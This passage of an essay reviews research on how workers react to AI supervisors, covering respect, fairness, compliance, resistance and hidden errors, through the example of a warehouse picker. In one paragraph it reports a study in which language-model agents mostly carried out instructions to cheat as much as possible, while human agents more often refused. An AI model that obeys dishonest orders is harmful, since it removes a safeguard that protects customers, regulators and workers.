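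In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a fifth experiment with 1,654 people in an organization, people judged algorithmic decisions less fair than identical human ones, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers also recount that Google's engineers rejected an algorithm for hiring and promotion, although management could show that it was efficient and just as accurate. Those engineers presumably understood better than most workers what an algorithm could do, so ignorance of the technology can't be the whole explanation.

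Newman and colleagues measured procedural fairness. Chun and colleagues' fourth study connects the same idea to respect through individualized consideration, the sense that an evaluation took one's own circumstances and qualities into account. On three items measuring this, the AI averaged 2.74 and the senior executive 3.23. A mediation analysis estimated that this difference accounted for 0.32 of the 0.45-point gap in respect, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.56. The estimate is the evaluator's effect on individualized consideration multiplied by the effect of individualized consideration on respect.

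The explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. The researchers varied the evaluator but only measured individualized consideration, so people who already felt insulted might have said afterwards that they hadn't been considered as individuals. Individualized consideration was also about as closely related to unbiasedness (0.73) as to respect (0.72), so people's answers may just reflect whether they liked the evaluation overall. A better experiment would vary how much an evaluator actually takes into account, for example by having one AI ask about Rosa's fourteen minutes and another ignore them.

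Some evidence also comes from people at work. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* found that workers' reports of algorithmic evaluation were related to their job satisfaction mainly through a feeling that the organization dehumanized them, and less through workload. If that is the causal path, lighter targets alone wouldn't help much. But these are associations, and workers who already feel dehumanized may be quicker to notice or suspect that an algorithm is evaluating them. The paper recommends explanations, human oversight and ways to contest a score, but acknowledges that it tested none of them.

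### Good news and bad news

An AI supervisor assigns shifts, awards bonuses and issues warnings, and people may object to it more for some decisions than for others. Bankins and colleagues studied this with 446 North American participants, each of whom read up to three of 24 scenarios. In each scenario, a manager or an "AI algorithm" made a decision about hiring, training, a bonus, work allocation, promotion or dismissal, and the decision went for or against the participant. The data behind the decision were the same in either case. All ratings below use a scale from 1 to 5.

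| Rating | AI, favourable | Human, favourable | AI, unfavourable | Human, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment | 3.29 | 3.88 | 2.92 | 3.06 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.78 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Feeling dehumanized | 3.42 | 2.53 | 3.62 | 3.05 |

People felt clearly less respected by the AI when the news was good, but when it was bad, the difference was small and not statistically significant. A company might conclude that it can safely leave bad news to software.

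The last row shows that people felt more dehumanized by an AI than by a person, whether or not the decision was favourable. Even a favourable decision from an AI felt more dehumanizing than an unfavourable one from a person. The respect scale may favour the AI, because it used all four of Colquitt's items, including the one on improper remarks, while Chun and colleagues used only three. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* found that criticism from an AI hurt employees' confidence in their own abilities more than criticism from a leader did.

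Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. "I am just a number not a human to it," one wrote. Others praised the AI for having no favourites, and participants worried about bias more often when the decision maker was human. People tended to call the decision data-driven when they got what they wanted, and to call the same data irrelevant or incomplete when they didn't.

In about 13% of the coded remarks about the AI, participants said it had neither respected nor disrespected anyone, or had been neither fair nor unfair, compared with 2–3% of remarks about human managers. Participants who said this about the AI held something like the attitude view of respect, but could not express it on the questionnaire. Someone who thinks software is incapable of respect still has to choose a number from 1 to 5, and may well choose a low one without having felt insulted.

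The evidence is less clear on whether the type of decision matters. Lee (2018) found that people accept algorithms more readily for mechanical tasks, such as scheduling, than for tasks that seem to need human judgement, such as evaluating someone's work. Bankins and colleagues found no significant differences among their six types of decision, even though one of them was work allocation. This may be because each of their scenarios told participants why the outcome mattered to them. Rosa might not mind if software assigns her to aisle 12 but care a great deal if it gives someone else her Saturday overtime.

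### Imagining an AI boss and having one

Most of the evidence so far comes from vignette studies, in which people imagine a decision. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, argue that vignettes exaggerate the dislike of AI managers because people are poor at predicting how they will feel, know AI managers mostly from critical press coverage, and may answer the easier question of whether they would welcome the change. Studies of workers who already have AI managers can understate the dislike, since those who hated the system may have left and those who stayed may fear that their employer will see their answers. These studies also often lack a comparable group with a human manager.

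In a survey of 488 people in the UK, designed to be representative, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice as many as disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. People who expected an AI manager to disrespect them were less willing to accept one (a correlation of −0.40).

Then they ran a small test with real decisions, hiring 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The workers took a 100-item personality test, knowing that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken it seriously and decide on a $1.30 bonus. Both applied the same criteria, such as whether someone denied being able to count to twenty-five. The next day, 363 workers came back for their verdicts, about half of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

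Workers who took the task seriously but wrongly lost the bonus thought this was about equally unfair whether a person or an algorithm had judged them. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference by about 18 to 1 for the fairness of the process and 16 to 1 for the fairness of the outcome. The workers' motivation and willingness to do a similar task again didn't differ either.

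del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, read these results as a gap between what people say about AI management in the abstract and how they react when they experience it. That may be right, but the comparison is loose. British survey respondents answered general questions about AI managers, while a different group of people did one fifteen-minute task. Mechanical Turk workers are also used to finding work and getting paid through a website, so a verdict from an algorithm may not have struck them as unusual.

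More importantly for dignity, the experiment measured procedural and distributive fairness but not respect. Its human manager was an unseen researcher who applied a formula and sent a one-line verdict. If people value human evaluators mainly for individual attention, it makes sense that participants saw no difference, because neither manager gave them any. The result is little evidence of what would happen if an AI agent replaced a team leader who knows Rosa. It is more relevant to replacing a remote human who approves a list of scores.

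In a later experiment, people spent longer working under an AI manager. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's avatar watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as a beginner (no bonus), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

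Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that judged progress by rules written by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet workers rated it as no less fair overall. Workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether a human manager's rating matched their own view of their skill, but much less on whether this AI's rating did. The researchers suggest that people are less likely to see disrespect in an impersonal system. When a human manager gave the rating after seeing the AI's recommendation, workers reacted much as they did to any other human rating.

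Workers did, however, rate a second AI as less fair. It was trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos and paid only 11 cents. It isn't clear whether the lower pay or the different logic was responsible. The players were also mostly young men who worked for about forty minutes, and the researchers had switched off chat between managers and workers, which removed much of what a good human manager could have offered.

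The Minecraft result seems at odds with Chun and colleagues' finding that people feel less respected by an AI. Both could be true if people miss the respect a person would show them but aren't insulted by a low score from a machine. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, an employer shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that an AI supervisor treats workers well, because workers might tolerate a pay cut from software when they would resent the same cut from a manager.

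### Systems that can hold a conversation

Many of these participants had a fairly primitive machine in mind. Bankins and colleagues described the machine as a set of rules or procedures. Chun and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2023, so the AI interviewers people remembered probably couldn't converse as well as current ones. A language model that asks questions and responds to the answers might seem to consider people individually, which would remove the main complaint.

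The last of the five studies in *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) was an early test using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. About 200 people invented a name for a coffee shop, received feedback from their manager, tried again and got a score out of 50. GPT-3 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told half the participants that the manager was a person. To make this believable, they made everyone wait twenty seconds for each reply.

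Before starting work, people who expected an algorithm also expected less politeness, dignity and respect than those who expected a person, a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. After the work, the gap was 0.43 standard deviations, with average ratings of 4.95 for the supposed algorithm and 5.49 for the supposed person. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that experience had closed the gap. People also trusted the supposed algorithm significantly less before the work, but that difference was no longer significant afterwards.

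Since everyone dealt with the same software, the label must have caused the gap. Better writing alone may therefore not remove it. An employer could close the gap by lying about who wrote the feedback, but that would undermine informational justice. Participants also answered questions about how the company treated people, so they held the employer responsible for giving them an algorithm.

Jago and colleagues suggest that loss of status also helps explain the gap. In their other studies, people assumed that a job under an algorithm must be simple and that others would look down on whoever did it. When 229 Americans in full-time work imagined an AI replacing their boss, they expected to lose status. Status of this kind is a form of contingent dignity, and it is not obvious that courteous software would restore it.

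More recent evidence is mixed. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 people to imagine receiving performance feedback. They told each person that it came from a human, an AI, a human revising an AI's draft, or an AI revising a human's draft. The source still affected people's reactions, while general anxiety about AI played a limited role. This was another vignette study, with about 48 people in each group.

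The largest experiment found more favorable attitudes toward AI. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned some 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The agent identified itself as an AI, as Jabarian explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025). Even so, both groups rated the interview and the recruiter about equally well, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). When applicants could choose, nearly four in five picked the AI, although applicants found it significantly less natural, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports.

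Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than Chun and colleagues' survey of remembered interviews. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that it comes from a single provider, labour market and type of job. A good interview rating also doesn't quite measure whether applicants felt respected. Perhaps most importantly, the AI only conducted the interviews. Human recruiters evaluated them and decided whom to hire, and the applicants knew this. People may not mind talking to a machine so long as a person judges what they said. That would be encouraging for an agent that collects Rosa's side of the story, but less so for one that also decides on her warning.

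The gap in felt respect had not closed with early language models, and it probably persists with current ones, at least when people imagine the machine evaluating them. It is unknown whether the gap would last through months of good treatment, because nobody in these experiments worked under an AI manager for more than about forty minutes. Over months, Rosa would learn far more from seeing what happened each time she replied to a warning than from the label on the first one.

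## What perceived disrespect does to compliance and oversight

A week after losing her Saturday overtime, Rosa finds another collapsed pallet in her aisle. Nobody has told her to clear it. If she squeezed past and kept scanning, her handset would record a perfect shift, but the pickers behind her would each lose a minute or two.

Researchers call this kind of help extra-role behaviour, meaning work that benefits colleagues or the employer but that the job doesn't require. A system like Rosa's handset can't require such work and doesn't record it, so if Rosa stops helping, the company will find out late, if at all.

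### From treatment to cooperation

She seems to have lost a shift because she cleared the last pallet, so self-interest alone would give her reason to stop clearing them. If the company gives the shift back without saying anything to her, she no longer has a financial reason to walk past the next pallet, but she might still do it.

The American social psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind offered an explanation in 1992 with their relational model of authority. They argued that people take an authority's conduct as information about their own place in the group. In its later form, the argument has three steps:

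- Treatment signals standing. If somebody hears Rosa out, she learns that the company regards her as a full member. If she gets a warning in capitals that she can't answer, she learns that it doesn't.
- Standing shapes identification. People who feel respected come to think of the group as theirs, and its success as partly their own.
- Identification shapes willing cooperation. People who identify with the group follow its rules when nobody is checking, and help without being asked.

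The word "willing" matters in the last step. A company can count scans, so it can get Rosa to scan faster by threatening her shifts, but it can't make her notice a loose shelf that way.

Tyler and Blader developed this into the group engagement model in 2003. They hypothesized that even pay affects cooperation indirectly, through what it implies about a person's place in the group. They argued that people care so much about courtesy and a fair hearing because these reveal the most about that place. Blader and Tyler tested the model in two field studies, reported in *Testing and extending the group engagement model* (2009). Employees' identification with their work group and organization was strongly related to whether they did work beyond their job requirements, and it explained the influence of other factors, such as fair procedures. The causal direction is less certain, because helping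 a lot may lead people to identify with their employer.

The wider evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *Justice at the millennium*, Colquitt and co-authors (2001) combined 183 studies of fairness at work. The four kinds of justice overlapped considerably, but each improved the prediction of how fair people thought their treatment was. They also related differently to outcomes such as job satisfaction, helping, withdrawal and performance. In a later meta-analysis of 493 independent samples, Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) examined why fairness goes with better work. Trust, commitment and similar signs of a good working relationship accounted for the link with performance and helping, but not for the link with counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or sabotage.

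That exception suggests that withholding help and doing harm have different causes. Rosa might stop clearing pallets because she no longer feels she belongs, but she would probably need to be angry to damage the handset. Colquitt and colleagues cite research in which a desire for revenge explained the link between unfairness and harmful behaviour.

Most of these figures are correlations, and a supervisor may be curt with people because they work badly. Experiments give better evidence of cause. In Greenberg's study of pay cuts, employees stole less when managers explained the cut fully and with regret. But nearly all this research is about human bosses, so we have to check whether each step still holds when the supervisor is software.

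### Standing and identification under software

In the experiment by Jago and colleagues, GPT-3 gave every participant feedback on names for a coffee shop. The experiment is a good test of the first step because everyone was treated the same way. The researchers also asked participants how much status they thought they had with the consulting company that employed the manager. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who expected an algorithm as their manager averaged 3.08 before the work began, and those who expected a person averaged 3.50. Afterwards, the averages were 3.17 and 3.63.

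So people drew conclusions about their standing before the manager had treated them in any way, and good treatment barely changed those conclusions. In the relational model, people judge their standing by how an authority behaves, but here they judged it by the company's choice of authority. Participants in the other studies took that choice as a sign that the work was simple. When 802 Americans imagined a data-management job under an algorithm or a person, they rated the job as less complex under the algorithm, and the gap was larger for a colleague's job (4.42 against 5.01) than for their own (4.46 against 4.78). A company that puts an AI supervisor over its pickers may therefore signal to them and the rest of the staff that it thinks the pickers' work is simple.

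But lower status doesn't always change what people do. In a third experiment, about 200 people who weren't working full-time expected less status under an algorithm than under a person (4.21 against 4.69). The researchers then offered to show them real job advertisements, and 51% asked for jobs with an algorithmic manager. Jago and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from the even split, because the study took place during the Covid-19 pandemic and some participants may just have been curious. Still, the result suggests that a questionnaire about status is a poor guide to who will apply for a job.

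The identification step is harder to test. People develop little loyalty to a fictional consulting company in a few minutes, so experiments of this kind can't show whether low standing erodes it. At work, Rosa can identify with the company or with the other pickers on her shift without identifying with the handset, and the software may affect those two loyalties differently. If it makes all the pickers feel unimportant, they could become more loyal to one another and less loyal to the company. Rosa might then keep clearing pallets for her colleagues' sake while ignoring every request from management.

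Some evidence suggests that workers judge a company by the software it uses to manage them. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Management*, Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 435 Uber drivers, who are officially independent and have no human supervisor. Drivers who thought the algorithms were fair, particularly in their outcomes, were more likely to feel that Uber supported them. The emphasis on outcomes fits the relational model less well, since that model gives more weight to treatment. Perhaps drivers who get little personal treatment judge the company by their earnings because those are the main thing it gives them.

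### Whom workers blame

When a human supervisor insults someone, that supervisor is obviously to blame, even if the company hired him. Blame for Rosa's warning is harder to assign because it could be the fault of the software, the firm that built it or the employer that installed it.

The meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues found that the link between fairness and behaviour was about as strong when the source of the treatment and the target of the behaviour differed as when they matched. Researchers on workplace fairness used to expect workers to direct their reaction at whoever had treated them unfairly, so that an unfair supervisor would lose the worker's help and an unfair company policy would reduce loyalty to the company. If this finding also holds for software, a company can't assume that workers who resent how a handset treats them will direct that resentment only at the handset.

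People can blame a machine directly if it seems to have intentions. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) tested this at an Asian university in *When your boss is a robot*. A robot supervised 179 students, each paired with an actor posing as another student, and twice told them that they had done very badly and were letting their partner down. For half of the students, the robot had an animated face, an American accent and the name Paul, while for the rest it had a blank screen, a mechanical voice and the name Robot 17,541. Afterwards, students could divert power from the robot by turning a knob numbered from 1 to 7. The researchers told them that the highest setting would put it into a state "like a coma".

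The theory was that people see a human-like robot as more capable of acting on purpose, so they take its criticism as abuse and retaliate. Students did rate the human-like robot as more capable of thinking and planning (5.41 against 4.92). Those who saw more of this capacity in robots also perceived more abuse, and those who perceived more abuse turned the knob further. In a statistical model, this chain added an estimated 0.08 points of retaliation.

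But students didn't punish Paul noticeably more than Robot 17,541. The correlation between the human-like design and retaliation was only 0.01, which works out at about 0.03 points on the knob:

$$\underbrace{0.03}_{\text{total difference}} \approx \underbrace{0.08}_{\text{through intentions and abuse}} + \underbrace{(-0.05)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Either the chain doesn't exist, or something else about the face and the name offset it. A second experiment, in which 164 students watched the robot criticize their partner, found a correlation of 0.07, also too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's subtitle, which says that workers "are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human", overstates these results.

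Students who perceived more abuse from the robot, such as rudeness or ridicule, retaliated by diverting more of its power. The correlation was 0.34 when they were the target and 0.28 when they were watching, so perceived abuse was associated with about 12% and 8% of the variation in retaliation. We can't tell whether perceived abuse caused the retaliation, because every student heard harsh criticism and the researchers had no polite robot for comparison. The result for onlookers matters because many workers in a warehouse could witness a coworker being criticized. On average, students who watched the robot criticize their partner perceived more abuse (5.65 out of 7) than students who were criticized themselves (4.84), although the two groups took part in separate experiments.

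A human who passes on a machine's verdict may be blamed for it. The Minecraft experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests this, since workers treated a human manager's AI-advised ratings as the manager's own. A team leader who reads out a model's scores is in the same position, and has less control over the result than the workers probably assume.

Neither Jago and colleagues nor Yam and colleagues asked about the software's maker. Rosa probably doesn't know which firm built her handset, and any complaint she makes will go to her employer.

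### Effort and resistance under a machine

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments on resistance. In the first, 107 people recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person. They remembered less autonomy under the AI (2.81 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger wish to resist, such as by gaming the system or leaving (3.54 against 2.93). Both resistance averages are below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant wasn't eager to resist either kind of monitor.

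Next, 157 students took part in a video call to think up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told them that either an AI or a research assistant was monitoring their work. After three minutes, the monitor told the group that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. The "AI" was a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". Each student then worked alone for five minutes and had a chance to comment on the study.

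Of the students supposedly monitored by an AI, 30.9% criticized the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI group also produced fewer ideas, 6.07 on average against 8.37. However, the human monitor had only dropped in to speak to the group, while the AI account stayed on screen throughout and sent its message in writing. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, using a silent account and a written message in both conditions. The differences shrank but didn't disappear. Seven of the 60 people monitored by the AI criticized the monitoring, and none of the 57 monitored by a person did. The AI group averaged 6.18 ideas, 20% fewer than the other group's 7.74.

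Schlund and Zitek interpret both the criticism and the smaller number of ideas as resistance to a loss of autonomy. Their data support this for the criticism, since people who felt less autonomous complained more, but not for the ideas, since the number people produced had essentially no relation to how autonomous they felt. One student wrote that the AI's message made the situation "more stressful and less creative", and stress could reduce output without anyone meaning to rebel. An employer who sees output fall after installing an AI supervisor shouldn't assume that workers are holding back on purpose.

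In the last experiment, 814 people imagined selling by telephone while an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. The purpose of the analysis was either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their development. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Purpose | Autonomy: algorithm | Autonomy: human | Intention to quit: algorithm | Intention to quit: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
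| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Development | 3.18 | 3.03 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a human and were slightly more inclined to quit, though the difference in quitting wasn't quite significant (*p* = 0.07). When the purpose was development, the algorithm did no worse than the human on either measure. For people under the algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, while replacing the algorithm with a human evaluator lowered it by only 0.28. If real workers react similarly, a company would reduce their intention to quit about three times as much by changing how it uses the recordings as by having a human review them.

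This also helps reconcile Schlund and Zitek's results with those of Raveendhran and Fast (2021), who found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved. They argue that tracking without a human observer feels more like information and less like control. That is plausible for a step counter, but the data from Rosa's similar-looking handset determine who gets overtime. Calling those data "developmental" wouldn't help for long once she had seen a colleague lose a shift because of them.

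*When robot becomes boss*, from SWPS University in Poland, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned participants to take instructions from a human experimenter or from Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. Participants worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot, and 63% obeyed it, compared with 75% who obeyed the human.

In the Minecraft and Mechanical Turk experiments, however, workers were no less motivated under an AI manager than under a human one. Dong and colleagues also criticize studies that use one-off tasks, unfamiliar work and a pretend AI, and Schlund and Zitek's theme-park sessions have all these features. But the Minecraft manager never interrupted anyone with a message that they weren't doing enough. People may tolerate a machine that scores them quietly more readily than one that interrupts them with criticism, but an experiment would have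 to vary the scoring and the messages separately to show this.

Almost none of these studies measures both felt disrespect and compliance. Schlund and Zitek measured autonomy, and the SWPS researchers compared a robot with a person. Yam and colleagues came closest, reporting a correlation between perceived rudeness and turning a knob. The claim that disrespect from an AI supervisor reduces compliance therefore combines two better-supported claims, that people often feel less respected by a machine and that people who feel disrespected by human bosses cooperate less.

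### When disobedience is useful

But weaker obedience is a benefit when the order is wrong. If the agent in Rosa's warehouse tells pickers to log breaks they didn't take, the company's customers, its regulators and certainly the pickers themselves should hope that some pickers refuse.

People seem reluctant to accept a machine's moral authority. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None described following its advice blindly, and when they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons. Unlike an adviser, though, an AI supervisor that controls next week's shifts can punish workers for disagreeing.

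When a company replaces a human supervisor, it also loses a safeguard, someone who could have refused to pass on an order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) compared human and machine agents given instructions in ordinary language. Nearly all complied when told to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, the machines overwhelmingly complied, while the humans were much more likely to refuse and act honestly, even though refusing lost them money. The language models in the study are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

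We can put the two effects together. A wrongful order gets carried out only if the supervisor passes it on and the worker obeys:

$$P(\text{carried out}) = P(\text{passed on}) \times P(\text{obeyed})$$

Suppose workers obey an AI supervisor 63% of the time, as in the SWPS experiment, and a human supervisor 75% of the time. If the AI passes on every order, wrongdoing is equally likely under either supervisor when the human passes on 0.63 ÷ 0.75 = 84% of wrongful orders. Workers' lower obedience to the AI therefore makes up for losing the human supervisor only if the human would refuse no more than about one wrongful order in six. Above that rate, replacing the human makes wrongdoing more likely. The obedience rates come from a laboratory and could differ for wrongful orders at work, but only their ratio affects the break-even point.

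Workers who ignore an AI agent because it has been insulting may ignore its correct safety instructions along with its improper ones. For safety, workers would ideally follow the agent's sound instructions and refuse its bad ones, which requires them to know the reasons for both.

### How workers resist on the job

Outside the laboratory, open refusal is fairly rare because it is easy to detect and punish. Gig workers in field studies used quieter methods. Möhlmann and Zalmanson studied Uber drivers in the 2010s and found them guessing at the app's rules, switching to competitors and manipulating the app. Some drivers agreed to log off at the same time so that the app would register a shortage and raise prices. Cameron and Rahman (2022) compared workers on two large platforms and found that they had the most room to resist before a job started, when choosing jobs and dealing with customers,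 and less as the job went on.

These tactics range from doing the bare minimum to organizing with others, and disrespect isn't the only motive for them. A driver who logs off to push up the price may just want more money. Quitting is also ambiguous, since gig workers leave for many reasons and a company that never asks won't learn which one applied. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) studied how online crowdworkers decide whether to comply with surveillance, alter it or resist it. They argue that a key influence is decontextualization, which also turned Rosa's fourteen minutes of clearing up into idle time.

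Similar conflicts occur in conventional workplaces. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) examined cases where AI systems allocated work or recommended actions. Workers said that colleagues and bosses assumed the AI's outputs were correct, which made it harder to deviate from them. Some people ignored the outputs anyway, and one manager complained that when they did, "it breaks everything for everyone else". Both sides had a point, since the manager could see how the tasks depended on one another, while the workers saw only their own assignments and had had little say in the system.

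The same research found that workers needed a way to contest patterns as well as single outputs. Each of Rosa's assignments might be defensible on its own, but she may still want to know why the same four pickers always get the heavy aisle. A reply button under each message doesn't let her ask that. If she can only object to the pattern by disobeying individual instructions, a fairly reasonable question will look like insubordination to the manager.

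How openly people resist also depends on what they stand to lose. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) describes workshops on AI clones of managers. One participant expected workers to refuse successfully in industries where talent is scarce. Another suggested that a union or other third party could organize collective appeals. One manager imagined a team that kept consulting its absent manager's clone, uncovered a series of his mistakes and got him demoted. A temporary picker with rent due is more likely to comply and say nothing than an experienced engineer, who might be able to refuse an AI boss.

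Resistance can also improve the system that workers are resisting. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026) uses interviews with 37 managers at digital labour platforms to examine whether workers inadvertently strengthen algorithmic management by resisting it. If enough drivers log off together, for instance, the company can see the pattern in its data and write a rule against it, so the next version of the app leaves them less freedom. Open complaints could have given the company the same information, along with the drivers' reasons for logging off.

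### What the company stops hearing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it or complain. Leaving shows that something is wrong, while a complaint can also identify the problem. Management researchers use "voice" to mean speaking up about problems or improvements at work. In *Procedural justice and voice*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2019) applied the group engagement model to voice, treating employees' experience of fair procedures as a source of their willingness to speak up. Speaking up takes effort, brings some risk and mostly benefits other people.

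Suppose the handset gets a reply button. Rosa reports that she spent her fourteen minutes of idle time clearing the aisle, and she gets the answer "Your feedback is important to us. The standard was not met." She may try again, but after a third answer like this she will probably stop. Fear of retaliation could silence her sooner, but even without it, seeing that her replies change nothing is enough to make her give up.

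Her silence changes the data that the company uses to judge the system. The company doesn't see all the wrong warnings, only those that somebody challenges:

$$\text{visible error rate} = \text{true error rate} \times \text{share of errors that workers report}$$

A system might issue 1,000 warnings a month, 100 of them wrong. At first, 60% of the wrongly warned workers object, so the company counts 60 errors, a rate of 6%. A year later, after many useless replies, only 10% object, so the company counts 10 errors, a rate of 1%. This looks like a great improvement on a manager's dashboard, but the system is as inaccurate as before. Even if the true number of errors had doubled to 200, the company would count only 20, a rate of 2%.

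A well-known hospital study found something similar under human supervisors. In 1996, Amy Edmondson compared medication errors across hospital units and expected to find fewer in the better-led ones, but those units had recorded more. Her explanation was that nurses there felt able to report mistakes while nurses elsewhere kept quiet, so an inspector who relied on recorded errors would have praised the wrong units.

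The remaining reports may also be unrepresentative. Workers with permanent contracts, good English and a friendly team leader have less to fear from complaining, so the company will hear mostly about the errors that affect them. For example, if the system is particularly bad at recognizing strongly accented speech, the workers affected may be the least likely to report it.

Gaming damages the data in another way. Once Rosa knows that only scans count, she can save a few easy items to scan during a slow period and leave the pallet where it is. Her record improves, but the pickers who have to walk around the pallet lose time, and the system marks them as slow. Someone studying the log would conclude that Rosa is the best worker in the aisle and have no reason to suspect that the ranking depends on who clears up.

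A scoring model can make this permanent if the company trains it on past decisions. Developers might well treat an unchallenged warning as a correct one. The model would learn to repeat its predecessor's mistakes, especially those that affected the workers least likely to challenge them. Human reviewers, who often approve what a system recommends, would have even less reason to question it.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Surveys link fair treatment to cooperation under human managers, Edmondson's study links leadership to the reporting of errors, and fieldwork shows gig workers changing their behaviour to suit an algorithm. It is only an inference from these findings that an AI supervisor's disrespect leads workers to stop reporting its errors, which raises its measured accuracy. A company could test this fairly cheaply by investigating a random sample of unchallenged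 warnings. If 20 out of 200 are wrong while the dashboard shows an error rate of 1%, workers either notice far more errors than they report or have no way of noticing them.

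## Assigning work, setting the pace and monitoring

Rosa lost her Saturday shift because of decisions the company made long before the pallet collapsed. It had set how the handset would choose her next item, how many items she should pick in an hour, which of her activities to record and how to turn that record into a score. The OECD's list of fifteen uses of algorithmic management covers these same areas, from allocating schedules to maintaining a performance leaderboard, and a company can do all of these things without sending Rosa a message.

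### Offers and orders

An AI supervisor can offer workers a task or order them to do it. Ride-hailing apps make offers, at least formally. The 21 drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed for a 2015 study had about fifteen seconds to accept each trip. The companies tracked how many trips each driver accepted, so refusing often was risky. Rosenblat and Stark's *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016) is a nine-month study of Uber drivers, based largely on the drivers' online forums. At that time, the app hid the destination until the driver accepted, and some trips turned out to be too short to justify the drive to the passenger.

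Uber has since begun to show many drivers the fare and destination in advance. This is an improvement, because Cameron and Rahman found that gig workers have the most freedom before a job starts. Many drivers say that they like working for an app and that it gives them choices. But a choice means little to a driver who doesn't know what the trip pays, or who gets worse trips after refusing one. Under those conditions the offer works like an order, yet the company can still tell an unhappy driver that she chose to accept it.

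Warehouse systems mostly assign work by direct order. *The Warehouse* (Delfanti, 2021), which centres on an Amazon site near Piacenza in Italy, describes how Amazon stores goods wherever there is space. Only the software has a record of where anything is, so even an experienced picker can't find an item without the scanner. In older warehouses, workers gained some standing from knowing where goods were kept.

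*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on two years of research with Amazon warehouse workers in the United States. Cheon followed three online communities run by workers and interviewed 16 members, each from a different warehouse and none a manager. People who join such forums may have stronger complaints than other workers. The workers effectively had two supervisors, since software timed them constantly while managers on the floor decided what to do about the numbers.

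The case for giving orders is that one worker's choice can burden another. Several interviewees said a picker could avoid a bad route by logging out of the scanner, waiting five minutes until the system gave the route to somebody else, and logging back in. The system is supposed to spread the work evenly, but a picker who dodges a long route hands it to a colleague.

Workers may also trust software to be impartial. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment by Bai, Dai and colleagues in a retail distribution warehouse. Workers who believed an algorithm had set their workload were on average 17.9% more productive than those who believed a manager had. The second group may have suspected the manager of favouritism. The experiment supports using software to hand out similar tasks, but it doesn't show how people react when the same software also times and disciplines them.

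Orders become demeaning when they stop workers from using what they know. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees complained of making the same trips back and forth only to follow the computer's instructions. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) reports similar complaints from call-centre workers. It draws on interviews in 2022 and early 2023 with 22 workers in the UK, at the telecoms company BT and the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. Many of the BT workers belonged to a union, which had helped recruit interviewees. One BT adviser knew nearly all the procedures by heart but still had to follow a script, which lengthened the calls that management wanted him to shorten.

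Human schedulers can be just as careless. A worker who had helped run picking at an Amazon warehouse told Cheon and Erickson that on busy days she would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget even to say hello. Software could prevent part of this by capping anyone's hours in the heaviest aisle. It could also assign tasks by default but let workers swap them, or refuse a few each week without giving a reason. To check whether the system is fair, the company could track how often each picker gets the heaviest aisle and whether people who refuse tasks get worse ones afterwards.

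### What an average does to Karl and Rosa

Amazon workers call the number of items they process per hour their "rate". In the communities that Cheon and Erickson studied, workers said the standard was more than 200 items an hour for a newly hired picker and 420 in peak season. One interviewee said managers treated even 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance unless the worker had a good excuse.

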